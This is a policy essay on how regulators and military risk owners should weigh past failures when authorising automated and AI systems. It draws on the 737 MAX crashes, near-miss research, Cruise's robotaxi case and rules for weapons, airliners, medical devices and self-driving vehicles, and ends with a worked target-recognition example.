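The 737 MAX had a flight-control function called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down if a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS followed rules written by programmers. On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered it on a Lion Air flight from Bali to Jakarta. With help from a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit, the crew switched off the electric system that MCAS used to move the tail, and they completed the flight. Lion Air returned the aircraft to service, and it crashed the next morning with a different crew, killing all 189 people on board.

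In early November the FAA issued an emergency directive to airlines as an interim measure. It warned that the fault could make the aircraft lose height and hit the ground, and it referred crews to existing procedures (House Transportation Committee, 2019). FlyerTalk's *DOT Inspector General Report Highlights 737 MAX Problems* notes that the directive did not name MCAS, which Boeing had left out of the pilots' manual.

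The FAA then estimated the risk of letting the aircraft fly. Its method multiplies estimates for each step in a chain of events, including how often the fault occurs and how often the crew fails to cope. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, the FAA expected a fleet of 4,800 aircraft to fly for about 30 years and assumed that 1 pilot in 100 would respond wrongly if MCAS activated by mistake. The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* gives the resulting estimate as 15.4 fatal crashes and 2,921 deaths if nobody corrected MCAS. That is about one crash every two years. The House committee says these figures already took the emergency directive into account.

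The FAA's Corrective Action Review Board in Seattle considered the estimate on 11 December 2018, and the aircraft kept flying. The FAA expected Boeing to have a correction ready by July 2019.

The FAA's own figures provide an argument for this, even though it sounds indefensible. They imply roughly one crash for every 9,400 aircraft-years. A fleet of about 390, the number in service by March 2019, would fly some 230 aircraft-years in the seven months until the correction, which puts the chance of another crash before July at only about 1 in 40. With the fleet life of 45 years that Good Morning America gives, the chance was nearer 1 in 60.

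The first crash was already a reason to doubt those figures. At that time, less than 20 months after certification, airlines had about 240 of the aircraft, so the fleet had flown for at most 400 aircraft-years. At the FAA's rate, the chance of a crash in that period was at most about 4%. The FAA had since warned the crews, but a warning is one of the weakest corrections, and this one did not name the function that caused the problem. If 1 pilot in 10 would respond wrongly instead of 1 in 100, the same calculation gives about 154 crashes over the life of the fleet and a more than 1 in 5 chance of a crash before July.

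The second 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board the Ethiopian Airlines flight. This crash alone doesn't prove the estimate wrong, because a 1-in-40 event sometimes happens, but two crashes in such a small fleet within five months are much harder to reconcile with it.

Later critics focused on the assumption about pilots. In a simulator in 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance expects pilots to recognise and react to that kind of fault in four seconds. Boeing noted the test in at least six internal documents, but the House Transportation Committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA. Robert Jones, a former FAA engineer, told The Columbian that for a different risk analysis he asked several FAA pilots to estimate the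 same kind of probability. Their answers varied hugely, and he settled on 1 in 100.

The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) found that the FAA's method had no proper way to assess how reliable crews are in different situations. The FAA's handbook also gave no guidance on uncertainty in the inputs. The expert panel could not examine the 2018 estimate because FAA management declined to discuss it. According to 2LT's *Some US FAA staff said Boeing 737 MAX should be grounded*, the transport department's inspector general reported in 2023 that the FAA lacked measured data on pilots' reactions.

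The FAA's replies have been inconsistent. Its head, Steve Dickson, told Congress in December 2019 that the agency had not known the root cause of the first crash when it made the estimate. He later said in a written answer that the FAA had known after the crash about the faulty sensor and how MCAS responded. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's senior safety official, defended the reliance on crews on the grounds that pilots are part of the system. But he did not know the details of the estimate, apparently including its figure of 15 crashes, and in February 2019 he and his colleagues described the Lion Air crash to members of Congress as a "one-off".

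### Why people count a lucky escape as a success

*How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) tested how people judge a near miss. Students, NASA employees and contractors rated the manager of a space mission. They all read about the same kind of decisions, but the mission succeeded in one version, failed in another and escaped failure by luck in a third. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both much higher than the manager whose mission failed.

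In a second set of experiments, participants had to decide whether to drive a Mars rover in bad weather. All of them saw the same failure data, but Dillon and Tinsley gave one group an extra paragraph about near misses. That group felt safer and chose to drive more often.

Some of this is reasonable, since someone who doesn't know how dangerous dust storms are should worry slightly less after surviving one. But participants in the first study gave the manager credit even though luck had visibly saved the mission. In remarks that appear in Ribbonfarm's *Should You Count Near-Misses as Successes or Failures?* (2012), Tinsley suggests that people protect their egos by attributing past events to their own control instead of chance.

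A later paper, *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012), found that near misses can also make people more careful. In scenarios such as an approaching hurricane and an oil rig in the path of a storm, participants who saw an earlier near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and took more risks, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. The wording of an incident report may therefore matter. "The guard let the ambulance pass" is accurate, but it sounds like a success. "Only the guard's look out of the window kept the patient from being delayed" describes the same event and is more likely to make a reader act.

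Some evidence from outside the laboratory supports this. Peter Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley studied US airlines from 1990 to 2007 in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (2016). The airlines became safer after accidents and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses without clear warning signs. The same researchers wrote all three papers, though, and none concerned AI. Errors by learned systems often have no clear warning signs, so the airline result is a reason to expect people to discount them too.

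### Delay also costs lives

People who want to move on from an old failure have better arguments than "it still works". One is that a system in storage can't protect anyone. The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon, takes this view in an AI strategy memo that Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026. The memo tells staff to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It doesn't define "alignment", which AI researchers generally use to mean how well a system's behaviour matches what people intend.

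To put this into practice, the strategy calls for the newest AI models to reach users within 30 days of public release. It also lists testing and certification among the areas where officials should remove obstacles, and creates a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* makes a related argument that, in office and maintenance work, a shrinking workforce could leave the department with too few people for the old methods and without the AI to replace them.

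The argument is strongest in war. Suppose that drones kill two soldiers a month at a base, and that a new defensive system would stop most of the attacks. The system once targeted a friendly helicopter in a trial, and correcting the fault would take six months. Around ten soldiers could die during that wait, so the commander has good reason to ask for an urgent waiver. But the commander also needs to know about the helicopter, because the base may otherwise discover the fault only when the system kills a crew. If the commander knows, the base can switch the system off while helicopters are landing and still keep most of its benefit.

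Urgency can therefore justify using a system with a known fault for a limited time and with precautions against that fault, but not hiding the fault, because nobody can decide that delay is the greater risk without estimating both risks. The memo also calls for projects in which "failure accelerates learning and improvement", which can't happen if the next project's team never learns about the failure.

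Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* criticises the strategy for measuring success by the rate of adoption, not by reliability or performance. This is slightly unfair, because the memo also calls for measures of "mission impact" and for funding decisions based mainly on impact and use. But neither speed nor use would reveal a problem like the false report on the Chinese ship, because a chatbot that writes such reports quickly could score well on both if nobody checked the cargo.

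### The alternative may fail more often

An official who rejects a faulty system has to rely on something else, often a person, and people make mistakes too. Counting the system's errors but ignoring human ones would be unfair and could be dangerous.

The remedy is to compare the two in the same conditions. Suppose that guards without the camera would misidentify 5 vehicles per 1,000 in dry weather and 8 per 1,000 in rain. With the base's six months of traffic, the options produce these errors:

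| Option | Errors in dry weather | Errors in rain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera in all weather | 45 | 150 | 195 |
| Guards alone in all weather | 225 | 40 | 265 |
| Camera in dry weather, guards alone in rain | 45 | 40 | 85 |

The camera does better than the guards overall, so its supporters would be right to object to a ban. But the best option is to use the guards in rain and the camera otherwise, and an official could work that out only if the camera's wet-weather failures had been recorded.

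The comparison is often harder than this because few organisations have kept a similar record of human errors. Human and AI errors can also differ in kind. Guards have different weaknesses, but every camera running the same AI model may mislabel the same ambulance, so an enemy who finds one error can use it at every base.

### The version that failed no longer exists

Suppliers can also argue that a failure belongs to software no longer in use. If engineers have retrained a model from scratch on different data, an official may learn very little about its new errors from the old ones. Developers also have less reason to correct faults if doing so never improves the record.

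This is a good argument for giving the failure less weight, by an amount that depends on tests of the correction. But replacing the model changes only part of what failed. After the false report on the Chinese ship, a new chatbot would not have changed the test that approved the old one, or the habits of an analyst who passed on its answers without checking them. After Boeing corrected MCAS, the crashes were still evidence that the FAA's figure for pilots' responses was unreliable, which matters for every other aircraft the agency assesses.

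A more recent problem with the same aircraft shows why. After two bird strikes in 2023, a device in the engines of the 737 MAX activated and smoke entered the aircraft. Hoodline's *Feds Rip FAA Over 737 Max Engine Smoke Scare in Cockpits* (2026) reports that an audit of 21 April 2026 found the FAA had largely followed its own policies, but its review board had not fully resolved several of the investigators' concerns. The permanent correction was still pending, and Boeing was still delivering aircraft that would need it. In the meantime, safety again depended partly on pilots, whom the auditors called "vulnerable" without better guidance, according to AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue*. The FAA agreed with the recommendations. The device is unrelated to MCAS, so a record sorted only by component would not connect the two cases.

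Frequent updates make it more important to keep records of old failures. If the Pentagon replaces its chatbots within 30 days of each new release, few versions will be in use long enough to build up a useful record, so an official who ignored every failure of a replaced version would usually have almost nothing to read. An old failure can be given almost no weight if the supplier has withdrawn the function that failed, but the entry is still useful because someone may later propose to bring the function back.

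### Counting reports discourages reporting

This is the hardest of these objections to answer because it concerns the reliability of the record itself. If reports make approval less likely, people who want approval will file fewer of them. An honest programme will then look worse than a secretive one, and officials will make worse decisions than they would without any reports.

Suppose two programmes each make 100,000 decisions in a year. Programme A files 50 near-miss reports, and programme B files 5. An independent team then checks a random sample of 2,000 decisions from each, and finds 4 errors in A's sample and 20 in B's. B makes errors about five times as often as A, but an official who judged them by the number of reports would have approved B.

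Protecting people who report failures helps, but a whole programme may still have an incentive to keep quiet. Officials can weaken that incentive by taking error rates from logs and random samples instead of the number of voluntary reports. They can also look more closely when a system has been used heavily for a long time without a single report.

This justifies leaving a number out of the decision, but not the failures it is based on. If A's reports describe a fault that could kill someone, the official has to know about it before approving A. The 50 reports also count partly in A's favour, since they show that its users notice errors and report them.

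## What authorisation rules say about past failures

Officials can't weigh a past failure if nobody tells them about it. Authorisation rules could require applicants to disclose earlier failures and officials to consider them. The rules could also allow an approval to be reopened after a later failure. The table compares six sets of rules on these points.

| Rules for | Must the applicant disclose earlier failures? | Must the decision-maker consider them? | Can a later failure reopen the approval? |
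|---|---|---|---|
| US autonomous weapons | No general duty, but engineers use past mishap data to identify hazards | No explicit duty | Not by itself; a substantial change requires a new review |
| AI in British defence | Information must accompany a model and should include known errors | The risk owner must understand the risk before anyone reuses a model | Yes; a system outside acceptable bounds must leave service until someone reviews it |
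| Legal review of new weapons | Not in the treaty | Only if they affect whether the weapon is lawful | Not in the treaty, but Red Cross guidance recommends it |
| US airliners | Yes, for safety-critical information | Yes, if they point to an unsafe feature | Yes |
| US medical devices similar to existing ones | No standard duty to list the earlier device's recalls | No explicit duty | Rarely; a recall usually leaves the clearance in place |
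| British self-driving vehicles | Withholding required safety information can be a crime | Only if they affect whether the vehicle is safe enough | Yes |

### American autonomous weapons

*DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) lists what three senior officials must verify before forces field an autonomous weapon. Several items concern future failures. The officials must verify that there is a way to monitor changes in the operating environment, data inputs and use that could contribute to failures, and that tests have shown engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour discovered in service. Once the weapon has passed its first operational tests, the Department of Defense collects data on it and tests any further changes to make sure they haven't degraded critical safety features.

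Nothing on the list concerns past failures. The officials must check that testing has assessed the weapon's reliability, so they would probably hear about a failure in the current tests. But the directive doesn't require the applicant to report accidents with an earlier version or with another country's weapon that uses the same model.

Past failures enter the process indirectly. The directive requires weapons to follow MIL-STD-882E, the system safety standard, under which engineers must use mishap data and lessons from similar systems when they look for hazards. An earlier crash should therefore appear in their hazard analysis, even if nobody mentions it to the senior officials. A near miss is less likely to appear, because the American mishap classes exclude events without injury or damage.

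A failure in service doesn't reopen the approval either. A modified version needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that it falls outside the earlier approval. Suppose a drone approved for use in the desert attacks a school bus there. Its approval stands because the drone hasn't been modified. Retraining its model might be a large enough change to require a new review. Improving only the operator's display probably wouldn't be, even if the display was the main cause of the attack. Commanders can still stop using the drone, and the department's principles for AI call for the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

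Little public evidence shows how senior officials have treated past failures in practice. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a department spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review. Breaking Defense (2023) suggests that either no proposed weapon had met the criteria or any that did had received a waiver, but adds that later Pentagon statements were more ambiguous. Human Rights Watch counts the waiver for urgent military need among the directive's loopholes.

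The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set a deadline of 3 September for updating the directive. It is unclear whether the defence secretary met it, so the account above describes the 2023 text. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that congressional Democrats worry the administration wants to use the update to weaken safety protocols. The directive's definitions are also in dispute, as Just Security pointed out in July. They matter for past failures because a weapon that doesn't count as autonomous needs no senior review, however bad its record.

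According to CSIS, the annual reviews that will follow put the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. Each review would be a good time to check whether recent failures had exposed a gap in the rules. A short addition to the pre-fielding list would close the most obvious gap by requiring officials to verify that they have seen the operating record of earlier versions.

Recent policy on counter-drone systems adds paperwork mainly for officials who delay or refuse requests to use them. Vincent reports that a corrected copy of Hegseth's memo, dated 5 November 2026, requires officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force. According to ExecutiveGov, a rejection also needs a signed explanation. Neither account mentions an equivalent record for an official who approves a system despite a known failure.

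Because only a refusal needs a signed explanation, an official who is unsure about an old failure has a reason to approve. The explanation could still improve the operating record, since an official who refuses a system because it once targeted a friendly helicopter would have to write that down. It would be fairer to ask for the same short explanation when an official approves a system despite such a failure.

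### The American testing manual

The Department of Defense's rules for testing AI deal with past failures in more detail than its rules for approving weapons do. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational tests, in which military users try a system in realistic conditions. Test teams must document unexpected behaviour and record the problems they find for use in planning later tests. Test plans must also identify how a system's performance is changing and how the changes relate to earlier tests.

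These duties continue after fielding. The programme manager must set criteria for when the system needs new tests and performance reports. Test organisations must support monitoring, including ways to return to an earlier version or a safer mode if the system performs badly. For the vehicle camera, the manager could require a new test if the system makes more than 2 errors per 1,000 vehicles in any month. The manual leaves the choice to the manager, who could also set the limit so high that it never triggers a test.

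The manual's rule on test data would make it easy to use past failures. Testers must keep an independent set of test data that they don't share with the developers, and this set should become more comprehensive over time. The manual doesn't tell them to add pictures from past incidents, but doing so would be a sensible way to expand the set. If testers added the mislabelled ambulance and fresh variants of it, they could test every later version on the same problem, using pictures the developers couldn't train on.

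The manual has two limitations when used for authorisation. The findings go mainly to people who plan tests, so the officials who approve a system may see only a summary. The manual also excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until the department has better methods for testing them, and therefore does not cover the chatbot in the Chinese ship case. Test plans for the systems it does cover must still allow for "hallucinations", a word people mostly use for false statements by chatbots.

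### AI in British defence

British policy comes closer to a duty of disclosure. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 Pt 1* (2024) requires any model developed for real-world use to come with the information people need to judge the risk of using, reusing or further developing it (paragraph 165). The risk owner must have access to this information before anyone reuses a model (paragraph 166).

The information "must" accompany the model, but the directive only recommends that it include known errors and weaknesses, using "should" instead. Known security vulnerabilities that remain in the design must be reported to the risk owner. Someone would therefore have to tell the base commander if an enemy could fool the camera with a painted pattern, but the directive only recommends disclosing that the camera mislabels ambulances in rain.

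The two paragraphs also concern models, while many failures come from the surrounding system. A supplier could list every kind of vehicle the camera mislabels without mentioning that guards at another base had stopped looking out of the window. The phrase "known errors" leaves unclear who has to know about them. A supplier that never checks the camera's labels against a gate log will have few known errors to report.

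Paragraph 91 is the clearest instruction in these military texts on what to do when a system fails in service. A system outside acceptable bounds must be taken out of use until someone reviews it. The camera's overall error rate was almost twice its limit, so the base would have to stop using the camera. The paragraph doesn't cover partial withdrawal, but switching the labels off in rain would bring the camera back within its limit and presumably satisfy the rule's purpose.

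The directive is less clear about how a system returns to service. The reviewer must wait until the risks "can be sufficiently managed", but the directive doesn't specify what evidence would show this. Its rules on updates require tests of old and new behaviour, which help if engineers have retrained the model but may not apply if they have only changed the guards' instructions.

Projects that can't meet a requirement may adapt it, provided they assess and manage the extra risk. This could become a way around disclosure if the supplier of a commercial model refuses to list the model's known errors and the project records that it couldn't comply. However, the directive requires the same confidence in AI the ministry buys as in AI it develops. A risk owner could therefore treat the missing list as a risk and ask for more testing to compensate.

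### Legal review of new weapons

Many countries must also check whether a new weapon is lawful. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires countries that have joined the protocol to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon's use in some or all circumstances. They must do this when they study, develop, acquire or adopt the weapon. The protocol binds the United Kingdom. The United States has not joined it but reviews its weapons under its own policy. Hegseth's memo sets a target of finishing legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within 10 days of the reviewers receiving the information they need.

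The article is a single sentence and doesn't mention failures, disclosure or second reviews. A past failure matters to a review if it affects whether the weapon is lawful. For instance, weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military target are unlawful, so a reviewer needs to know how often a targeting system picks the wrong object. One mistaken attack does not normally make a weapon unlawful, because reviewers judge it by its expected use. But a series of similar mistakes can show that the reviewers' expectations were wrong.

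The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published a guide to these reviews in 2006. It recommends that reviewers look at technical performance, including the accuracy of the targeting mechanism and its failure rate. It also advises countries to review a weapon again if they modify it, or if new information emerges about its performance or effects. The ICRC's advice would fill the gap in the treaty, but it isn't binding. Countries seldom publish their reviews, so outsiders can't tell how often they follow it.

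Learned systems make it harder to decide whether a weapon counts as "new". Putting a new explosive in a missile plainly modifies it, but a supplier may retrain a targeting model every few weeks, and a full legal review each time would be impractical. Reviewers could instead approve a range of performance, such as a maximum rate of wrong targets in each environment, and require a new review if tests or incidents show that the weapon is performing outside that range.

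### Airliners

American aviation law has the strongest rules on all three points. It developed around programmed systems, but most of it doesn't depend on how the software works.

After the two 737 MAX crashes, Congress passed a law in December 2020 that requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about an airliner when they apply for approval of its design. They must describe any system that, like MCAS, can change the flight path without a command from the crew, and how it can fail. They must also tell the FAA if they have concluded that a failure could be catastrophic, as Boeing's own test pilot concluded about MCAS in 2012. The duty to disclose continues after approval, and manufacturers must separately report defects that have led to events such as fires or engine failures.

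The FAA can't approve a design that has an unsafe feature, so it has to consider a failure that points to one. If it later finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist or develop in other aircraft of the same design, it can issue an airworthiness directive. Operators may then fly the aircraft only as the directive allows. In November 2020, for example, the FAA ended the 20-month grounding of the 737 MAX with a directive that required new flight-control software before the aircraft returned to service.

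An agency with the power to reopen an approval may not use it well. The FAA's emergency notice after the first MAX crash was also an airworthiness directive, but it only warned crews. The two directives differed because the FAA judged the risk differently, not because its legal powers were different.

In aviation, a good record can also help an applicant. A manufacturer can apply to have a new model approved as a change to an old design, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX, which is based on a design first approved in 1967. The changed parts must normally meet current safety standards, but there are exceptions, including one for cases where doing so wouldn't materially improve safety. FAA guidance allows manufacturers to use the older aircraft's service experience to argue for that exception. This gives them even more reason to leave out past failures, so the duty to disclose those failures becomes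 more important.

### Medical devices

Most AI medical devices in the United States reach the market through a process called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate. The two must have the same intended use. Any technical differences must not raise different questions about safety or effectiveness, and the new device must be as safe and effective as the predicate.

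The applicant must declare that it has omitted no material fact, but it has no standard duty to list the predicate's recalls. By law, it can't use a predicate that the FDA has removed from the market or that a court has found to be adulterated or misbranded. But manufacturers begin most recalls themselves, so a recalled device usually remains an acceptable predicate.

Suppose software A misses small tumours and its maker recalls it to correct the fault. A second company can still get clearance for software B by comparing it with A, and a third can then compare software C with B. The third company might not mention A in its application, even if all three products use similar methods and share the weakness.

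*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia et al., 2023), a study in the medical journal JAMA, examined how often this happens. It covered 156 devices that had gone through the 510(k) process and had a Class I recall, the most serious kind, between 2017 and 2021. Kadakia and colleagues could identify the predicates of 127, and 56 of those 127 devices (44%) had a predicate with a Class I recall of its own. Companies had used 104 of the 156 devices as predicates for 265 later ones, and 50 of the 104 were predicates for at least one device that also had a Class I recall.

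Devices with a recalled predicate had 6.4 times the risk of a Class I recall compared with matched devices (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4).

This doesn't show that the new devices inherited their predicates' faults. Some products, such as ventilators, are riskier than others, and a ventilator's predicate is normally another ventilator. Matching reduces this problem but may not remove it. A recall can also result from a bad batch of parts, which wouldn't affect another company's design. The study covered medical devices in general, so it doesn't give a figure for learned software. Even so, a sixfold difference is large enough that a reviewer should want to know whether a predicate was recalled and why.

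The FDA proposed something close to this in September 2023, in draft guidance on choosing predicates. It recommended devices with no unresolved safety problems in their design or use and no design-related recalls. It also recommended that manufacturers explain their choice in the application's public summary. The guidance was still a draft in 2025, and FDA drafts aren't meant for use until finalised. Even a final version would be a recommendation, so a company could still choose a recalled predicate.

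In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), Lee and colleagues matched the FDA's list of 950 AI devices, up to November 2024, with its recall records. They found 182 recalls involving 60 devices, or about 6% of those listed. Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of the recalls, and lost or delayed functions for another 44. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance. The researchers linked recalls to a lack of clinical validation, meaning tests of how well a device works for patients. Publicly traded companies made a little over half of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls.

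The study has several limits. Many AI devices are recent, and one that the FDA cleared in early 2024 can only have had an early recall by November, which raises the share of recalls in the first year. Large companies may sell more copies of each device or monitor them better, so their recalls don't prove their devices are worse. A recall may also have nothing to do with the device's AI model. The recall records, like the MAUDE database, lack exposure data, so the researchers couldn't calculate a failure rate.

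The early recalls still suggest a weakness in clearance by comparison. If many faults appear in a device's first year, it may become a predicate before anyone knows about them. The FDA could ask for an update on the predicate just before each decision, which would be a very small burden on the applicant.

When the FDA authorises an AI device, it can also approve a plan for future changes, including how the company will retrain and test the model. The company can then make those changes without a new application. This avoids repeated paperwork for routine updates, but it also gives reviewers one less chance to see the failures that led to an update. A plan could restore that chance by requiring the company to return to the FDA after a serious incident.

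### Self-driving vehicles in Britain

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company that has or is seeking authorisation for a self-driving vehicle can commit an offence by giving the regulator false or misleading safety information, or by withholding information it has to provide. A manager nominated by the company can also be liable. If a death or serious injury follows, the maximum sentence rises to 14 years in prison. The company has a defence if it took all reasonable precautions.

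The regulator can also change, suspend or withdraw an authorisation, so a later failure can reopen the decision. Detailed regulations set out what companies must provide. If these require only information about crashes, a company could lawfully omit near misses and the failures of an earlier software version. The government planned to have the Act fully in force in the second half of 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how well the offence works.

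### Cruise

The case of Cruise, an American robotaxi company, shows why such a duty might be necessary. In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission voted three to one to let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours. The city's fire department had objected, describing dozens of occasions when driverless cars got in its crews' way. One commissioner who voted in favour acknowledged that there was not yet enough data to compare the cars with human drivers. The commission had therefore heard about past failures but had no measure of how much weight to give them.

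On the evening of 2 October, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped on top of her. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to about 7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated the crash for Cruise, found that the car had mistaken the collision for a side impact. Pulling over makes sense after a minor side impact because it clears the road, but this car should have stayed still because a person was under it. Both the trained models and the programmed rules in Cruise's software apparently contributed, since the car misjudged the collision and then followed its planned response. In November the company recalled 950 cars to change how they behave after a crash.

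Cruise's staff knew about the dragging by the next day, when they met officials from the city, the state and NHTSA. They planned to show a video of the whole event rather than describe it. A later inquiry by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise had hired, found that poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing the full video clearly, and that Cruise's staff didn't mention the dragging aloud. Cruise also left the dragging out of its early statements to journalists and its first written reports to NHTSA.

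California's Department of Motor Vehicles learned of the dragging from another government agency. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, saying that the cars were not safe for public use and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The utilities commission suspended Cruise's permit to carry passengers the same day. Cruise then stopped driverless operations across the country. Its chief executive resigned in November, and the company dismissed nine other senior staff in December.

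Quinn Emanuel found poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive them. Cruise commissioned the inquiry, so the findings about its motives deserve some caution. A year later, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation.

The penalties came from three bodies:

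| Body | Date | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500 |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million, with extra reporting duties |
| US Department of Justice | November 2024 | $500,000, under an agreement that put off prosecution |

The fines add up to about $2.1 million. General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise by the time it stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, so they would hardly have mattered to it. Losing the permits did much more damage. The Department of Motor Vehicles might have suspended them even if Cruise had been open with regulators, because the car's behaviour was dangerous. But Cruise would then have had only a technical fault to fix, and regulators would have had more reason to believe what it said about the fix.

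The case also shows that an applicant can hand over evidence without disclosing the failure, because an official who receives a long video or a large log file can easily miss the few seconds that matter. A disclosure rule should therefore require the applicant to describe the failure in words and attach the evidence.

The threat of suspension may deter a defence supplier less than it would a taxi company. An army at war can't easily stop using the only drone that protects its bases, and the supplier knows this. The army has more influence before it signs the contract. It can then require the supplier to disclose failures that occurred with other customers or in earlier versions, and make part of the payment depend on that disclosure.

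## Deciding on a new authorisation: a worked example

After a supplier discloses a system's failures, the risk owner still has to decide what those failures mean for the next use. It helps to choose the method in advance, because people who choose one after seeing the results can usually find one that gives the answer they want.

### A procedure for the risk owner

1. Obtain the whole operating record. It should cover earlier versions and other organisations' use of the system, with the exposure, incidents, near misses and corrective actions for each. The risk owner should also ask in writing whether anyone has refused or suspended the system.
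2. Check the record against sources the supplier doesn't control. Flight or maintenance logs can confirm the hours, other customers can confirm the failures, and a random sample of stored outputs can reveal errors that nobody reported.
3. Ask of each failure whether the component, the conditions and the operator's task will recur in the new use. A failure caused by snow matters little in a desert. A failure that nobody can explain counts in full, because nobody knows what conditions it needs.
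4. Judge the evidence for each correction, including whether the units that will use the system have installed it.
5. Calculate the upper bound on the failure rate with the contested events and again without them. If both results fall on the same side of the limit, the risk owner can leave the argument about those events unsettled. Otherwise the decision depends on them.
6. Choose an outcome and write down the reasons, the figures and the assumptions.

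| Outcome | When the record supports it |
|---|---|
| Approval | The upper bound is within the limit even with the contested events, and the new conditions resemble the old ones |
| Approval with limits | The record supports some conditions but not others, and the equipment or a named person enforces the difference |
| Monitored trial | The record is promising but doesn't settle the question, and other safeguards can catch a wrong output |
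| Refusal | The system probably exceeds the limit, or the supplier won't provide the record |
| Withdrawal | The record shows that an existing use exceeds its own limit |

Withdrawal is on the list because a new application may be the first occasion on which anyone adds up the whole record.

### An invented case

The following case is invented. An army uses a target-recognition aid on its surveillance drones in a dry highland region. A learned model labels the vehicles in the video, and an operator decides whether to report any of them as targets. The aid has run there for 12,000 hours, and a command on a wet, busy coast now wants to use it.

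A misidentification is "serious" if the aid labels a civilian vehicle as military and the operator reports it as a target. The coastal command's risk owner allows 5 of these per 10,000 hours and wants 95% confidence that the true rate is below that limit.

In its application, the supplier reports the 12,000 hours and no open failures. The risk owner asks for the full record and finds three serious misidentifications. Staff at headquarters stopped all three before anyone fired.

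| Failure | What happened | Cause and correction |
|---|---|---|
| Tanker | The aid labelled a water tanker, seen from behind, as a missile launcher | The training data had few such pictures; engineers retrained the model |
| Display | A label stayed on the screen after the camera had moved to a bus | The display code had an error; programmers corrected it |
| Tractor | At dusk, the aid labelled a tractor and trailer as a towed gun | Investigators couldn't reproduce the error; cause undetermined |

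The supplier left out the tanker and display failures because it had corrected them, and the tractor failure because nobody could reproduce it. The hours match the drones' flight logs. A border police force also uses the aid and remembers no serious errors, but it never logged its hours, so the risk owner can't add its use to the exposure.

All three failures could recur on the coast. Water tankers are rare there, but fuel tankers serve the port. The display is the same, and the unexplained failure can't be ruled out.

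If the risk owner leaves the three failures out, the upper bound is 3.00 ÷ 12,000, or 2.5 per 10,000 hours, and the aid passes easily. With the failures included, the bound is 7.75 ÷ 12,000, or about 6.5, and the aid fails. (The earlier section on weighing failures explains where 3.00 and 7.75 come from.)

The simple estimate, 3 failures divided by 12,000 hours, is also 2.5 per 10,000 hours. A supplier could therefore count every failure and still quote the same reassuring number, so the risk owner should always ask whether a figure is an estimate or an upper bound.

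### What credit the corrections deserve

Testers tested both corrections. They replayed the display failure 60 times on each version of the code. The old code failed every time and the new code never did, so the new code's chance of failure per replay is at most about 5%. For the tanker failure, they took 200 new pictures of tankers from behind. The old model mislabelled 60 and the retrained model mislabelled 6, so the measured fix effectiveness is 0.9.

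If the corrected aid had flown the same 12,000 hours, there is a probability of roughly 0.95 × 0.9, or about 85%, that neither failure would have happened. That sounds like a good reason to drop both, and the result depends heavily on whether the risk owner does so:

| Treatment of the failures | Number counted | Upper bound per 10,000 hours | Result against a limit of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out all three | 0 | 2.5 | Pass |
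| Full credit for both corrections | 1 | 4.0 | Pass |
| Credit for the display correction only | 2 | 5.2 | Fail |
| No credit | 3 | 6.5 | Fail |

Dropping the display failure is reasonable. The fix changed ordinary code that does not affect the model, so the 12,000 hours are still evidence of how the model labels vehicles.

The tanker failure is different because correcting it meant replacing the model. To reach 4.0, the supplier has to exclude the failure because the model is new, yet count the 12,000 hours as if the model were the same. A regression test can't justify counting those hours. At 20 vehicles an hour, the highland drones saw about 240,000 vehicles and made one serious misidentification for every 80,000. Even if retraining had doubled that rate, a test on 5,000 ordinary pictures would probably not reveal it.

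The supplier could instead offer the old model with the corrected display. That version has two failures on its record, so it would need 12,600 hours in total, only 600 more than it has. But it would operate next to a port full of fuel tankers, and the model mislabels 30% of tankers seen from behind. The risk owner would be knowingly accepting that fault, and an overall rate within the limit is a poor reason to do so.

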